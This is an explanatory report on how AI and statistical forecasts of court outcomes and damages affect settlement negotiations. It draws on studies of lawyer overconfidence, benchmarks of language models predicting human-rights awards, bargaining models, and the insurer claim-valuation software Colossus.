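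Newer models have come out since Stillwell and Harrington ran their test, so their results do not set a limit on what language models can do. GPT-5.4, a successor to one of the four models they tested, barely beat the base rate on the small set of Strasbourg cases that Raina and colleagues gave it. It also did poorly at predicting sums of money, as described below.

### How well lawyers predict their own cases

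A forecast that is right 61% of the time may still be useful if the alternative is a lawyer's guess. Lera and colleagues cite three studies that suggest lawyers often guess poorly.

In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), Jane Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues asked 481 American litigators for the minimum result they were aiming for in a case heading to trial, and how confident they were of getting it. When the cases ended, 44% had fallen short of that minimum. The lawyers were overconfident as a group, and more experienced lawyers were no better calibrated than the others. Asking some of them beforehand to list reasons they might fail made no difference.

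In *Let's Not Make a Deal* (2008), Randall Kiser, Martin Asher and Blakeley McShane measured the cost of such misjudgments by comparing each side's last offer with what the court or arbitrator awarded in 2,054 cases where settlement talks had failed. The plaintiff would have done at least as well by accepting the defendant's offer in 61% of the cases, and the defendant by accepting the plaintiff's in 24%. These mistakes cost defendants about $1.1 million on average, compared with about $43,000 for plaintiffs.

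Refusing a settlement can be reasonable even if the plaintiff then loses at trial, so these figures do not show that 61% of plaintiffs were foolish to refuse. For example, a plaintiff might turn down $50,000 because she has a 40% chance of winning $200,000. Her claim is worth $80,000 on average before costs, so refusing is reasonable if a trial would cost her less than $30,000. But she has a 60% chance of winning nothing, in which case the study would count her decision as an error. The study also leaves out everyone who judged their case well enough to settle. It is good evidence that failed negotiations are costly, but weaker evidence of how well the average lawyer forecasts.

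An experiment can separate bias from bad luck by giving everyone the same case file. In *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining* (1993), George Loewenstein and colleagues gave 160 students the papers from a real lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. They assigned each student to one side and offered a small bonus for correctly guessing what a judge had awarded. Students playing the plaintiff guessed higher than those playing the defendant, even though both had read the same papers and had a reason to be accurate, a pattern called self-serving bias. Pairs whose guesses were further apart were less likely to settle, as the arithmetic of the settlement range would predict. The subjects were students, but real litigants in Mexico City have shown similar overconfidence.

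People without a stake in the case do not have this bias, though they still make many mistakes. For *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (2024), two doctoral students specialising in UK employment law each read the facts and claims of 1,371 employment tribunal cases and predicted the results. The students' average scores on the study's measures were between 0.67 and 0.69, where 1 is perfect. The facts came from decided cases, so a lawyer would find it harder to predict the result of a pending claim.

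We can't tell from these studies whether a machine would beat a lawyer at predicting the same pending lawsuit. Lera and colleagues did not ask any lawyers to predict their test cases. A lawyer in a live case also knows things that are not in any court file, such as what the client admitted in private or how far the other side has already moved in negotiations. The contest in the 2002 term was fair because both sides predicted the same cases at the same stage with roughly the same information, but it concerned an unusual court. The evidence on ordinary cases supports only the narrower claim that lawyers tend to be too confident about their own cases, while the model's rare confident forecasts mostly come true. A lawyer who strongly disagrees with one of those forecasts has good reason to look at the case again.

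### Accuracy claims that are hard to check

Companies that sell forecasts often advertise a single percentage. Pre/Dicta, an American firm, has advertised 85% accuracy in predicting how judges will rule on motions to dismiss. That figure means little to a buyer who doesn't know how often judges grant such motions. The buyer also cannot check it unless the company publishes its test cases and the dates of its predictions.

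Outside tests of commercial products can be very small. In one published by National Law Review, testers gave three legal AI products, CoCounsel, Harvey and Protégé, the same materials from one pending Supreme Court case. The case, *Chatrie v. United States*, concerned a police warrant for the location data of phones near a crime. All three predicted that the Court would reverse the lower court, two by 5–4 and the third by 7–2. To their credit, the testers published the predictions before the ruling. But the side that appeals has historically won about two-thirds or more of the Court's cases, so even three correct predictions would be weak evidence that the products are accurate.

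Another common problem is quoting the best score out of many. The founder of FantasySCOTUS writes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* (2026) that the contest's best players predicted up to 85% of cases correctly. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman's *Crowdsourcing Accurately and Robustly Predicts Supreme Court Decisions* analyses more than 600,000 predictions from the contest, made by over 7,000 people. If 100 players each had a 75% chance of getting any given case right, about four of them would score 85% or more over a 56-case term by luck alone. A company that tests many versions of its program and advertises the best score overstates the program's accuracy in the same way.

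Public contests with a fixed set of questions avoid this. *The Economist* has built a program called SCOTUSbot, which imitates each justice based on past votes, speeches and writings. The magazine's article *How the Supreme Court both checks and empowers Donald Trump* calls earlier versions "reasonably accurate", which is hard to interpret without a base rate. But the magazine also entered the program in Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge*, where members of the public also forecast cases from the 2025 term. Anyone selling forecasts of civil cases could similarly publish dated predictions for a list of pending lawsuits and report every result.

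### Predicting the sum of money

A settlement depends on how much the plaintiff would be awarded as well as on her chance of winning, so two sides can agree on the odds and still fail to settle. Suppose both think the plaintiff has a 50% chance, and a trial would cost each of them $10,000. If she expects an award of $150,000 if she wins and the defendant expects $80,000, she will want at least $65,000 to settle and he will pay at most $50,000.

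How much a court will award is much harder to predict than who will win. Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is a Human Right Worth?*, tested more than a dozen programs on the compensation that the European Court of Human Rights awards, without a published formula, for suffering and other harm that has no market price. The data cover 14,575 cases, and the 2,897 test cases are all later than the training cases. The programs had an easier task than a real forecaster because they received the facts as stated in the final judgment, along with the rights the Court had found violated.

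| Method | Average error | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the median award from earlier cases | €11,006 | €3,200 |
| Best program (boosted trees) | €9,881 | €2,315 |
| GPT-5.4, simple instructions | €25,438 | €4,800 |
| GPT-5.4, step-by-step instructions | €16,266 | €5,000 |
| GPT-5.4, step-by-step, with up to five similar earlier cases | €22,051 | €5,500 |

The best program cut the average error by only 10% compared with predicting the same amount every time. Its average error was more than four-fifths of the average award, which was about €11,700 in the test cases. A few very large awards account for much of that error, but the program's errors were also large in typical cases. The median award was €3,400, and half of the errors were larger than €2,315.

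GPT-5.4 did worse than the constant guess with all three sets of instructions. The language models in the study often gave sensible-looking reasons and then a sum on the wrong scale. They frequently multiplied a plausible amount by the number of applicants, which is not how the Court calculates awards. In a case with 195 applicants, Qwen3.5-Plus predicted €1.5 million, and the Court awarded €7,500. The Court awarded nothing in a third of the test cases, and the models failed to recognise most of these.

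When Pu and colleagues gave two language-model systems the amount the applicants had claimed and the Court's own reasoning about compensation, errors fell by about half, to roughly €8,800. A negotiator would know the amount claimed but not the Court's reasoning. Pu and colleagues note that several awards may be legally defensible on the same facts, so some of the error may be impossible to remove. They say nobody should use their models to set a starting figure for settlement talks.

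American awards vary even more. *Quantifying Social Inflation in Liability Insurance with Advanced Statistical Methods* (Fung, Ma and colleagues, 2026) covers 74,188 verdicts and settlements from 2009 to 2024. About one award in twenty was typically ten or more times the median. When awards are this uneven, a forecast of the typical award can badly understate what a claim is worth. If nine juries out of ten would award $100,000 and the tenth would award $2 million, the typical award is $100,000 but the average is $290,000. A walk-away value should be calculated from the average, which depends mostly on the rare case that a program is least able to predict.

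Fung and colleagues found that jury awards more than doubled between 2020 and 2024, after adjusting for inflation and for changes in the kinds of case. A program trained only on verdicts up to 2020 would therefore have predicted less than half of what juries awarded in comparable cases in 2024. Settlements in the same database rose much less, and often by no more than chance could explain. A plaintiff who valued her claim in 2024 from past settlements would therefore have asked for much less than one who used recent verdicts.

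## Turning a forecast into an offer

A negotiator with a forecast of the odds of winning and the award still has to name a sum. The forecast gives the settlement range, but the sum agreed within it depends on how the two sides bargain. Economists usually assume either that the sides equally split what they save by avoiding a trial, or that one side makes a final offer that the other can accept or refuse. Researchers have tested only some of the resulting predictions, in laboratories and in a field experiment in Mexico City.

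### Splitting the saving

Let J be the sum the court will award if the plaintiff wins, p her chance of winning, and cP and cD the trial costs of the plaintiff and the defendant. Her walk-away value is pJ − cP, and the most the defendant will pay is pJ + cD. The settlement payment t that lies halfway between them is

t = pJ + (cD − cP)/2

If the plaintiff has a 50% chance of winning $100,000 and a trial would cost each side $10,000, t is $50,000. If the trial would cost the defendant $30,000 instead, t rises to $60,000, because he saves more by settling. If software cut only the defendant's costs, from $10,000 to $4,000, t would fall to $47,000, although the plaintiff's case would be as strong as before.

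The even split comes from the mathematician John Nash. Daughety (1997) explains in *Settlement* that Nash listed conditions a reasonable bargain should meet, such as wasting no money and treating identical bargainers identically. Nash proved that only one outcome meets them all, without describing the haggling itself. The formula therefore suits two parties who know the same things and are equally able to bear a loss at trial.

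The same forecast produces a much more lopsided settlement when one side can make a final offer. In the example with equal costs, if the plaintiff can make one last demand, she asks for $60,000 and the defendant pays, since a trial would cost him as much. If the defendant makes the last offer, the plaintiff gets $40,000.

### Bringing two estimates together

When the sides disagree about the odds, each has its own p. Call the plaintiff's estimate of her chances pP and the defendant's estimate of them pD. They can settle only if

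(pP − pD)J ≤ cP + cD

The left side is their disagreement in dollars, and the right side is what they save by avoiding a trial. If they settle and split the saving, the formula for t uses the average of pP and pD in place of p. Optimism therefore raises a plaintiff's settlement, unless she is so optimistic that the two sides can't agree. A plaintiff who puts her chances at 65% when the defendant says 50% gets $57,500 instead of $50,000, but at 75% she gets no deal, because the $25,000 disagreement exceeds the $20,000 saving.

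Suppose the sides at 75% and 50% both see a forecast of 60%. If they believe it completely, the settlement range becomes $50,000 to $70,000 and they settle at $60,000. If each moves only halfway towards the forecast, to 67.5% and 55%, the disagreement shrinks to $12,500, which is small enough for them to settle, at $61,250.

A forecast can have this effect even if it is wrong. If both sides believed a forecast of 80% for a claim with a true chance of 50%, they would settle just as readily, at $80,000. A higher settlement rate among a vendor's customers therefore shows that they trust the forecasts, but it doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate.

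### One insurer and 100 claims

The result is different when only one side has the forecast. Suppose an insurer faces 100 claims, each worth $100,000 if the claimant wins. Half are strong, with an 80% chance of winning, and half are weak, with a 20% chance. A trial costs each side $10,000, and the insurer makes one final offer on each claim.

Without forecasts, nobody can tell strong claims from weak ones, so every claimant puts her chance of winning at 50% and accepts $40,000. The insurer pays $4.0 million in total, and no case goes to trial.

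Now suppose that only the insurer has accurate forecasts and that claimants learn nothing from the offers they get. All of them still hold out for $40,000. The insurer pays that on the strong claims, because each would cost it $90,000 at trial. A weak claim would cost it only $30,000 at trial, so it offers too little and lets the claimant sue. It spends $2.0 million settling the strong claims and $1.5 million on the weak ones, $3.5 million in all. The weak claimants win $1.0 million at trial but spend half of it on their own costs, so claimants as a group keep $2.5 million. The remaining $1.0 million covers both sides' trial costs. Compared with settling every claim at $40,000, the insurer saves $500,000 and claimants lose $1.5 million.

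If both sides have the forecasts, a strong claimant will accept no less than $70,000 and a weak one will accept $10,000. The insurer offers those sums and pays $4.0 million, the same total as when nobody had forecasts, but stronger claims now receive more. Each claimant gets $10,000 less than her expected award. Without forecasts, the strong claimants got $40,000 less than theirs and the weak ones got $20,000 more. By the expected-award test, shared forecasts make these settlements fairer, though they leave the weak claimants with less money.

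### When claimants learn from the offer

The insurer's $500,000 gain depends on claimants not noticing the pattern in its offers. If it offers $40,000 only on strong claims, a claimant who gets that offer can infer that her chance of winning is 80%. If she does, she will refuse, because her claim is worth $70,000 to her at trial. The insurer then pays $90,000 instead of $40,000. If ten of the 50 claimants with strong claims refuse, the insurer loses the whole gain.

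If every claimant reasons this way, the insurer has to offer $70,000 on strong claims. It would like to offer $10,000 on weak ones, but if claimants always accepted $10,000, it could offer that on strong claims too. Claimants can trust a low offer only if they refuse low offers often enough that bluffing saves the insurer nothing. On a strong claim, a low offer costs the insurer $10,000 if the claimant accepts and $90,000 if she refuses. When claimants refuse three-quarters of the time, the average is $70,000, the same as an honest offer. A claimant with a weak claim loses nothing by refusing, because she can expect $10,000 either way.

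The insurer now spends $3.5 million on the strong claims. The weak claims add $1.25 million, an average of $25,000 each, because three in four go to trial. The total is $4.75 million, which is $750,000 more than the insurer would spend if nobody had the forecasts. A higher refusal rate would increase the total further.

This calculation reverses the roles in a model that Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde published in 1986, in which the plaintiff knows the true size of her losses and makes the final demand. Daughety and Reinganum (2014), in *Settlement and Trial*, point out that her private knowledge hurts her because she has an incentive to exaggerate, so the defendant can't simply take her word. The insurer has the same problem with its low offers. If it could prove what its forecasts were, it would show the 20% forecasts to the claimants concerned, they would accept $10,000, and its bill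 would fall back to $4.0 million.

Few claimants will calculate a refusal rate. Someone without a lawyer who sees a single offer and doesn't know the insurer uses software is closer to the claimant who learns nothing. A lawyer who handles hundreds of claims against the same insurer has a better chance of noticing which cases get quick offers. How much the insurer gains therefore depends on whom it faces and on which parties buy forecasts.

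### When only the claimants know

*Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information* (Bebchuk, 1984) gives the standard account of settlement when only one side has private information. The defendant knows how likely a court is to find him liable, and the plaintiff, who does not know, makes a single demand. Defendants with poor defences pay it, and those with good defences go to trial. She could avoid more trials by asking for less, but she would then collect less from those who would have paid the higher sum. She therefore demands enough that some defendants refuse, so cases can fail to settle even when both sides are rational.

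The same thing happens in the 100-claim example if only the claimants have forecasts. The insurer can offer everyone $70,000, which all will accept, at a cost of $7.0 million. It can also offer everyone $10,000, which only the weak claimants will accept, and fight the strong claims at $90,000 each. The second option costs $5.0 million, so the insurer chooses it. Under Daughety's condition for this choice, the low offer is cheaper whenever more than a quarter of the claims are weak. If fewer than a quarter were weak, the insurer would offer everyone $70,000, and the weak claimants would gain because it couldn't tell them from the strong ones.

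| Who has forecasts | Strong claims | Weak claims | Insurer spends | Claimants keep | Both sides' trial costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | settle at $40,000 | settle at $40,000 | $4.0m | $4.0m | none |
| Insurer only; claimants learn nothing from offers | settle at $40,000 | go to trial | $3.5m | $2.5m | $1.0m |
| Insurer only; claimants learn from offers | settle at $70,000 | a quarter settle at $10,000, the rest go to trial | $4.75m | $4.0m | $0.75m |
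| Claimants only | go to trial | settle at $10,000 | $5.0m | $4.0m | $1.0m |
| Both | settle at $70,000 | settle at $10,000 | $4.0m | $4.0m | none |

Claimants as a group receive $4.0 million in every row except the second, where they receive less because they misjudge their own claims and the insurer knows it. Their total never rises above $4.0 million because the insurer always makes the final offer. With an even split and shared forecasts, they would get $80,000 and $20,000, or $5.0 million in total.

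One-sided forecasts also change which cases reach a judge. Plaintiffs win 80% of trials when only the claimants have forecasts, and 20% when only the insurer has them. The claims are the same in both situations, and half of all the plaintiffs would win if every claim were tried. Because of this selection effect, a program trained only on the judgments would make inaccurate predictions about the claims that settled.

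Some evidence from real disputes suggests that private information matters. Daughety cites a 1991 study in which Henry Farber and Michelle White used a hospital's records and found that unequal information affected how often and how fast cases settled.

### Paying for a prediction

In the 100-claim example the forecasts cost nothing. In *Demand for Artificial Intelligence in Settlement Negotiations*, Gans (2024) asks who would buy a forecast. In his model, a company sells a forecast of the trial's outcome at a posted price. The two sides can settle immediately. If they don't, either side can buy the forecast and show it to the other or keep it private, and then they bargain again. They split any saving from settling evenly. Gans assumes that the forecast is always right and that each side knows whether the other has bought it.

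A plaintiff who buys a forecast will show it to the defendant only if it predicts that she will win. If she keeps quiet, the defendant, who knows she bought it, can guess that it predicts a loss. Both sides therefore end up knowing what the forecast predicts.

The same reasoning works for a forecast with several possible scores. Suppose a plaintiff's forecast could be 80%, 60%, 40% or 20%, all equally likely. If only plaintiffs with 80% showed their forecast, the defendant would treat a silent plaintiff as having 40%, the average of the other three scores. Plaintiffs with 60% would then do better to show theirs. That would lower the average among silent plaintiffs to 30%, so those with 40% would show theirs too. In the end, only plaintiffs with 20% would have nothing to gain by showing their forecast.

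Suppose a plaintiff has a 50% chance of winning $100,000, and a trial would cost her $10,000 and the defendant $30,000. Without a prediction of the outcome, both sides would accept any settlement between $40,000 and $80,000, and they settle at the midpoint, $60,000. With an accurate prediction, half the time they learn that she will win, so the range rises to between $90,000 and $130,000 and they settle at $110,000. The other half of the time they learn that she will lose, and she drops the case and gets nothing. Her average payment is therefore $55,000, which is $5,000 less than without the prediction, and the defendant saves that amount. She gets less because a plaintiff who is going to lose can no longer use the threat of an expensive trial to get a payment.

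The defendant would therefore pay up to $5,000 for the prediction, but Gans shows that the defendant will not need to buy it. If it costs $4,000 and he buys it, he can expect to pay $59,000 in all, and the plaintiff can expect to receive $55,000. Before he buys it, both do better by settling at $57,000, which is $55,000 plus half the price. The company then sells nothing, but the possibility of a purchase has still cost the plaintiff $3,000. Gans suggests this is a reason for such companies to sell subscriptions, as legal AI firms generally do, instead of charging by the case.

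The company does better when the sides disagree. Suppose the plaintiff puts her chances at 75% and the defendant puts them at 25%. Their estimates of the expected award differ by $50,000, which is more than the $40,000 a settlement would save, so without a prediction they go to trial. Each expects the prediction to favor their side, and neither will settle on the other's terms before seeing it. The prediction is worth $17,500 more than going to trial to the plaintiff and $27,500 more to the defendant. If it is priced at $20,000, the defendant buys it and they no longer need a trial. If their trial costs were equal, each would prefer that the other pay for the prediction. Gans leaves open whether they might buy it jointly.

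He also extends the model to courts where the loser pays both sides' costs, but his settlement condition for them has a sign error. With that error, two sides who both put the plaintiff's chances at 60% could not settle, so his conclusions about the loser-pays rule are unreliable. Thompson gives the correct condition, (pP − pD)(J + cP + cD) ≤ cP + cD.

### Imperfect forecasts and hidden purchases

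Real forecasts are far from perfect. Gans writes that an imperfect one would attract less demand but leave his main results unchanged. That is only partly true in the $60,000 example. If the perfect prediction is replaced with a forecast that puts the plaintiff's chance of winning at either 80% or 20%, the sides settle at $90,000 when it is 80%. When it is 20%, her claim is still worth $10,000 at trial, so she does not drop it, and they settle at $30,000. The average settlement is $60,000, the same as without the forecast.

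As Gans predicts, nobody buys this forecast. But its existence no longer lowers the settlement, because the defendant has no reason to buy it and cannot credibly threaten to. The defendant's $5,000 came entirely from cases that the plaintiff abandoned, and with these costs she abandons a case only if her chance of winning is below 10%.

The assumption that each side knows what the other has bought matters more for fairness. A subscriber can run a forecast on any file without telling anyone. In the example of the 100 claims, a claimant might think there is an even chance that the insurer has a forecast for hers. The insurer would show her a 20% forecast but hide an 80% one. If she hears nothing, either the insurer has no forecast and her chance of winning is still 50%, or it is hiding an 80% forecast. The first explanation is twice as likely as the second, so she raises her estimate only to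 60% and accepts $50,000. If the insurer is hiding a forecast, her claim is worth $70,000 to her.

If the insurer in fact has forecasts for all 100 claims, it now pays $50,000 on each strong claim and $10,000 on each weak one. The total is $3.0 million, less than in any row of the table. This saving comes partly at the expense of strong claimants and partly at the expense of insurers without forecasts, because claimants are just as suspicious when those insurers stay silent and hold out for $50,000 on every claim.

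People also infer less from silence than the theory requires. *Costly Voluntary Disclosure in a Signaling Game* (Pecorino and Van Boening, 2019) reports a laboratory experiment in which volunteers bargained over a simulated lawsuit. The plaintiff knew whether her case was strong and could pay to reveal it. In theory, every plaintiff with a strong case should reveal it and every plaintiff with a weak one should stay silent. In the experiment, 67% of those with strong cases revealed them and 75% of those with weak cases stayed silent. If half of all plaintiffs had strong cases, about three in ten of the silent ones would too. Silence suggested a weak case, but a defendant who took it as proof would often have been wrong. Plaintiffs who revealed strong cases earned more by doing so, as the theory predicts.

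A court could instead order a party to reveal what it knows. Daughety and Reinganum describe a 1989 model by Joel Sobel in which the defendant must disclose his private information once the plaintiff has refused his first offer. In the model, this rule always makes a trial less likely and leaves the plaintiff better off and the defendant worse off. These results apply when only the defendant must disclose, and when he discloses facts about his own case. A forecast is an opinion about facts that both sides may already have, so a court might treat it differently.

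### If the court used the forecast

In all these models a judge decides the case without looking at the forecast. Casey and Niblett (2020), in *Will Robot Judges Change Litigation and Settlement Outcomes?*, considered how settlements would change if courts used algorithms to make or assist their decisions. They returned to the question in *Problems with Probability* (2025), with the example of a $1 million claim that has an 80% chance of success. Today the parties should settle it for about $800,000. If the court ruled for the plaintiff whenever the forecast exceeded 50%, this plaintiff would be certain to win and the settlement would move towards $1 million, while a plaintiff with a 20% chance would get nothing.

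The effect is greatest for claims with chances near 50%. Claims with chances of 49% and 51% now settle for similar sums, but under this rule one would be worth nothing and the other $1 million. The parties would then fight over which program the court should use, because two reasonable programs can easily differ by two percentage points on the same file. Forecasts are also least reliable in this range, where a small error could change the payment by $1 million.

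Casey and Niblett accept a 50% threshold for disputed facts, such as who was driving a car, because there is a true answer and the rule minimizes errors. But they object to using it for predicted rulings. If judges would find for the plaintiff in 80 of 100 similar cases, the threshold changes the result in the other 20.

They consider three other ways to turn a forecast into a ruling. A court could award damages in proportion to the plaintiff's chance of winning. An 80% chance would bring 80% of the damages, which would keep settlements near $800,000, but a defendant with a 2% chance of losing would have to pay something every time. A court could instead pick 80 of every 100 plaintiffs with an 80% chance at random to win in full, which would also preserve the settlement value but would decide cases by lottery. Or it could use forecasts only where they are below 5% or above 95% and leave the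 rest to judges. This would have little effect on settlements, but it would clear less of the backlog, and a court under pressure might keep extending the use of forecasts to more cases. Niblett co-founded Blue J, which sells legal predictions, so his warning against ruling by prediction is more notable.

### When software makes trials cheaper

AI can also make settlement less likely without forecasting anything. As Thompson argues, it can make trials cheaper, which reduces cP + cD. The plaintiff at 65% and the defendant at 50% can make a deal only while settling saves more than their $15,000 disagreement. Thompson cites research by Choi and colleagues (2023) in which generative AI made lawyers 12% to 32% faster at legal tasks. If trial costs fell by 12%, settling would save $17,600 and the two sides could still make a deal. If costs fell by 32%, settling would save only $13,600 and the case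 would go to trial. Both figures assume that clients get the whole benefit, but lawyers could use some of the time saved to do more work on each case.

Thompson expects the number of trials to rise most in tort cases such as car accidents, where the parties usually had no contract beforehand. In contract disputes, AI also pushes the number of trials down by helping lawyers write fuller contracts that leave less to argue about. Thompson's argument is purely theoretical and doesn't account for AI's ability to forecast outcomes. A shared forecast reduces pP − pD, while cheaper litigation reduces cP + cD, so a product that provides both could make settlement more or less likely.

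More trials are not necessarily bad for claimants. The formula for t assumes that the plaintiff would go to court if talks failed, as do most models of settlement, Daughety and Reinganum note. A plaintiff with a 50% chance of winning $16,000 has an expected award of $8,000. If a trial would cost her $10,000, she would expect to lose money by going to court, and an insurer that knows this can offer her nothing. If software reduces each side's trial costs to $5,000, her walk-away value becomes $3,000, and an even split of the $10,000 saved by settling gives her $8,000 in total.

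## Which parties have forecasts

Large insurers have used software to value injury claims since the 1990s. Some large companies and law firms now have programs that predict how a lawsuit will end, and some plaintiffs' firms test a claim on hundreds of paid mock jurors before they decide how much to ask for. People who cannot afford a lawyer mostly have only a general-purpose chatbot. These tools estimate different things, so two opponents who both use AI may bargain with very different information.

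### Counting past rulings and predicting the next one

Much of the "litigation analytics" that lawyers buy consists of counts, such as how often a judge has granted a certain kind of motion. LexisNexis, Westlaw and Bloomberg Law, the biggest legal research companies in the United States, all sell these counts, and lawyers have to work out what they mean for their own cases. Predictive tools instead take details of a case and return a probability or a sum of money. Blue J sells one for tax disputes, and Docket Alarm has sold one for patent suits. Such tools are often expensive or closed to outsiders.

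A count of a judge's past rulings gives a base rate for that judge. Suppose she has granted six of ten motions to dismiss in employment cases. With so few rulings, her underlying rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%, and the count doesn't reflect whether this plaintiff's complaint is unusually strong. Counts can also vary between research products. When researchers used several products to count the summary judgment opinions (rulings that can end a case without a trial) one Texas judge had issued in patent cases, the totals ranged from nine to 32.

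A lawyer's win rate is also easy to misread. A lawyer who wins 80% of her cases may be very good, or she may turn away weak cases. If she makes an exception for a friend with a weak case, the friend should not expect an 80% chance of winning.

### How Colossus values an injury

The best-documented private forecasting tool is Colossus, which Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC) sold to insurers. Allstate was the first to use it, and most large American property and casualty insurers have used it since, according to Engstrom. Romano (2012) lists two rival products, Claims Outcome Advisor and Claims IQ. *AI in the Insurance Industry* (2026) reports that 80% of insurers have added AI to their claims handling or plan to within a year, though that figure includes uses other than valuing claims.

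Before Colossus, an adjuster (the insurer's employee handling a claim) typically multiplied the medical bills by two or three, then changed the result based on experience. Senior staff sometimes met to compare an injury with earlier settlements and verdicts. Colossus is software meant to reproduce those meetings, as Claims Journal's *When Using Colossus Independent Judgment Is a Must* (2013) explains.

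After investigating Allstate, state regulators described the program in an agreement attached to the Idaho Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* (2010). The adjuster enters the injury, the treatment and the prognosis. About 10,000 rules turn these into severity points, from zero to hundreds of thousands. A curve then converts the points into a dollar range for general damages, which cover pain and other harm that has no bill. The adjuster separately enters medical bills, lost wages, any deductions and the claimant's share of the blame.

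Suppose an injury scores 500 points and the curve converts that score to about $20,000. Medical bills and lost wages of $10,000 bring the total to $30,000. If the adjuster decides that the claimant was 20% at fault, the total falls to $24,000. The program does not estimate fault, so the $6,000 reduction depends on the adjuster's judgment.

The dollar values come from tuning, in which the insurer matches recent settlements to severity points and redraws the curve. Allstate did this every 12 to 18 months and had separate curves for 119 regions. When tuned this way, Colossus estimates what insurers have been paying for similar injuries, which may be well below what a court would award.

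The choice of settlements for tuning therefore matters. Engstrom cites a former Allstate claims manager who testified that the company told her to leave out jury awards and any settlement above $50,000 when she helped set up the Kentucky database in 1995. Suppose ten people with the same score had settled, eight for $30,000 and two for $100,000. The average is $44,000, but without the two large settlements it is $30,000. Later claimants with that score would start from a figure nearly a third lower, although no rule about injuries had changed.

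### What regulators and courts found

Regulators from Florida, Illinois, Iowa and New York led the Allstate investigation, which began in 2009. Their examiner spent more than 8,500 hours on it and had data on nearly two million claims. The regulators "did not identify institutional issues involving underpayment of claims". They wanted Allstate to manage more closely how it chose settlements for tuning Colossus, but found no evidence of impropriety in any particular choice. A New York official told PropertyCasualty360 (2010) that Colossus had been a "black box" to regulators and that Allstate's use of it had not always allowed for regional differences.

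Allstate agreed to tell claimants that it might use Colossus. It also agreed to pay $10 million to 45 states (Insurance Journal, 2010). The money was mainly for training the states' examiners, and none of it was for claimants.

The regulators had planned to read individual claim files if necessary but decided they didn't need to, so they made no finding on whether Allstate had paid any particular person fairly. A program could underpay people with one type of injury without the underpayment showing clearly in company-wide data. The Consumer Federation of America's *Insurers Can Manipulate Computer Systems to Broadly Underpay Injury Claims* (2012) called the examination incomplete because it covered only one insurer and one program. Romano, who wrote the report, had been Allstate's top expert on Colossus but was by then campaigning against it.

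Insurers differed in how strictly they made adjusters follow the software. The regulators found no evidence that Allstate required adjusters to settle within a range of Colossus's figure. A more senior employee set a range for each negotiation, and over 90% of the claims settled inside it. In 2004, a federal court found that adjusters at Farmers, another large insurer, needed a supervisor's approval to pay more than the Colossus range.

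Claimants also sued CSC and many insurers in Arkansas. The proposed class action covered more than a million people and alleged that 500 insurers had used CSC's software, according to *Computer Sciences Corporation achieves settlement in computer software class action* (2010), by CSC's law firm, Jones Day. The settlements could have cost defendants more than $293 million, including over $65 million for one plaintiffs' lawyer, according to Legal Newsline's *'Colossus' class action costing defendants more than $293 million*. A defendant may settle to avoid the cost of a long case, so these sums do not establish that the software led insurers to underpay anyone.

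A later case concerned a different Allstate program, which reviews medical bills. Claims Journal (2020) reported that a federal judge in Denver said the plaintiff had no evidence that using the program was unreasonable in itself.

### Whether Colossus lowered payments

People with inside knowledge have put the savings at up to about a fifth.

| Who gave the figure | What they said | Main weakness |
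|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, Allstate's consultants | Average payments fell by around 20% on claims valued with Colossus | McKinsey was judging a project it had worked on |
| A CSC executive, in court records | Some insurers saved around 19% | CSC sold the software, and the figure covers only some clients |
| Former employees and other witnesses | Some insurers cut values by 10–20% across the board | The evidence concerns particular insurers |

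None of these figures compares similar claims handled with and without the software. Allstate redesigned its whole claims process at about the time it introduced Colossus. It also stopped offering reasonable settlements for many minor soft-tissue injuries, such as strained necks, if the car had less than $1,000 of damage. Either change could explain part of the fall.

Some of the savings may also have come from paying less on exaggerated claims, as Engstrom acknowledges. If a quarter of claims were exaggerated and an insurer cut its payments on them by 80%, its average payment would fall by 20% without any genuine claimant losing money. Cutting every payment by 20% would produce the same average. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to compare payments with what courts awarded for similar injuries.

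Even a claimant who knew that an offer was too low might have had little choice but to accept it. Engstrom puts the median jury award in a car-accident case at $17,000 in 2005, of which a lawyer working for a share would get only about $5,500. Few lawyers can afford to try many cases for that. McKinsey told Allstate to "win by exploiting the economics of the practice of law". A better forecast would not have made the trial affordable for the claimant's lawyer.

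### Why large companies may have the better forecasts

Engstrom uses Colossus to argue that forecasting will favor parties that are already strong, because they have the records of past settlements and the money to hire analysts. Outsiders cannot easily assemble such records, because about half of the injury claims in which the claimant has a lawyer end before anyone files a lawsuit, and many others end in a voluntary dismissal that doesn't state the amount paid. Small injury firms would have to pool their records to compete, but they have not organized a joint response to Colossus in two decades.

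The second example is a set of tools that Walmart developed with the law firm Ogletree Deakins and the technology company LegalMation. The tools draft court papers for employment disputes and customers' slip-and-fall claims. They also reportedly predict how a case will end and what it will cost to fight, based partly on who the plaintiff's lawyer is. A company with such a tool can settle early with plaintiffs who have strong claims and good lawyers, then fight the rest. Engstrom calls the result the "litigation of losers". The public record fills up with weak claims and low awards, and judges in many states use past awards to decide whether a new one is reasonable.

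The argument about access to data is stronger than the evidence on outcomes. Engstrom notes that plaintiffs won 70% of federal judgments in 1985 and about 40% or less in recent decades, and that median state jury awards fell by 40% between 1992 and 2005, after adjusting for inflation. Much of this decline happened before tools like Walmart's existed, and Engstrom lists several other possible causes, including changes in the law and in the mix of cases. Fung and colleagues found that jury awards have since risen sharply. Engstrom also concedes that a company sometimes gains by sharing its forecast, since that can avoid a needless trial.

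### Eviction, debt and benefits cases

Very few forecasting tools exist for people facing eviction, a debt suit or the loss of benefits. A developer needs records of many past cases to build one, but the state courts and agencies that handle these disputes often keep their records in separate systems and rarely release them in bulk. Private companies that have collected court records charge high fees for them. An insurer can spread that cost over hundreds of thousands of claims, but tenants and benefit claimants cannot pay much, so developers have little reason to build tools for them.

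Legal aid offices have mostly built software for simpler jobs than forecasting. Community Legal Services in Philadelphia uses a program that checks whether a client can clear a criminal record and helps fill in the forms. A law clinic at Duquesne University made one that checks whether a parent has grounds to appeal a child support decision, but neither program estimates the chance of success.

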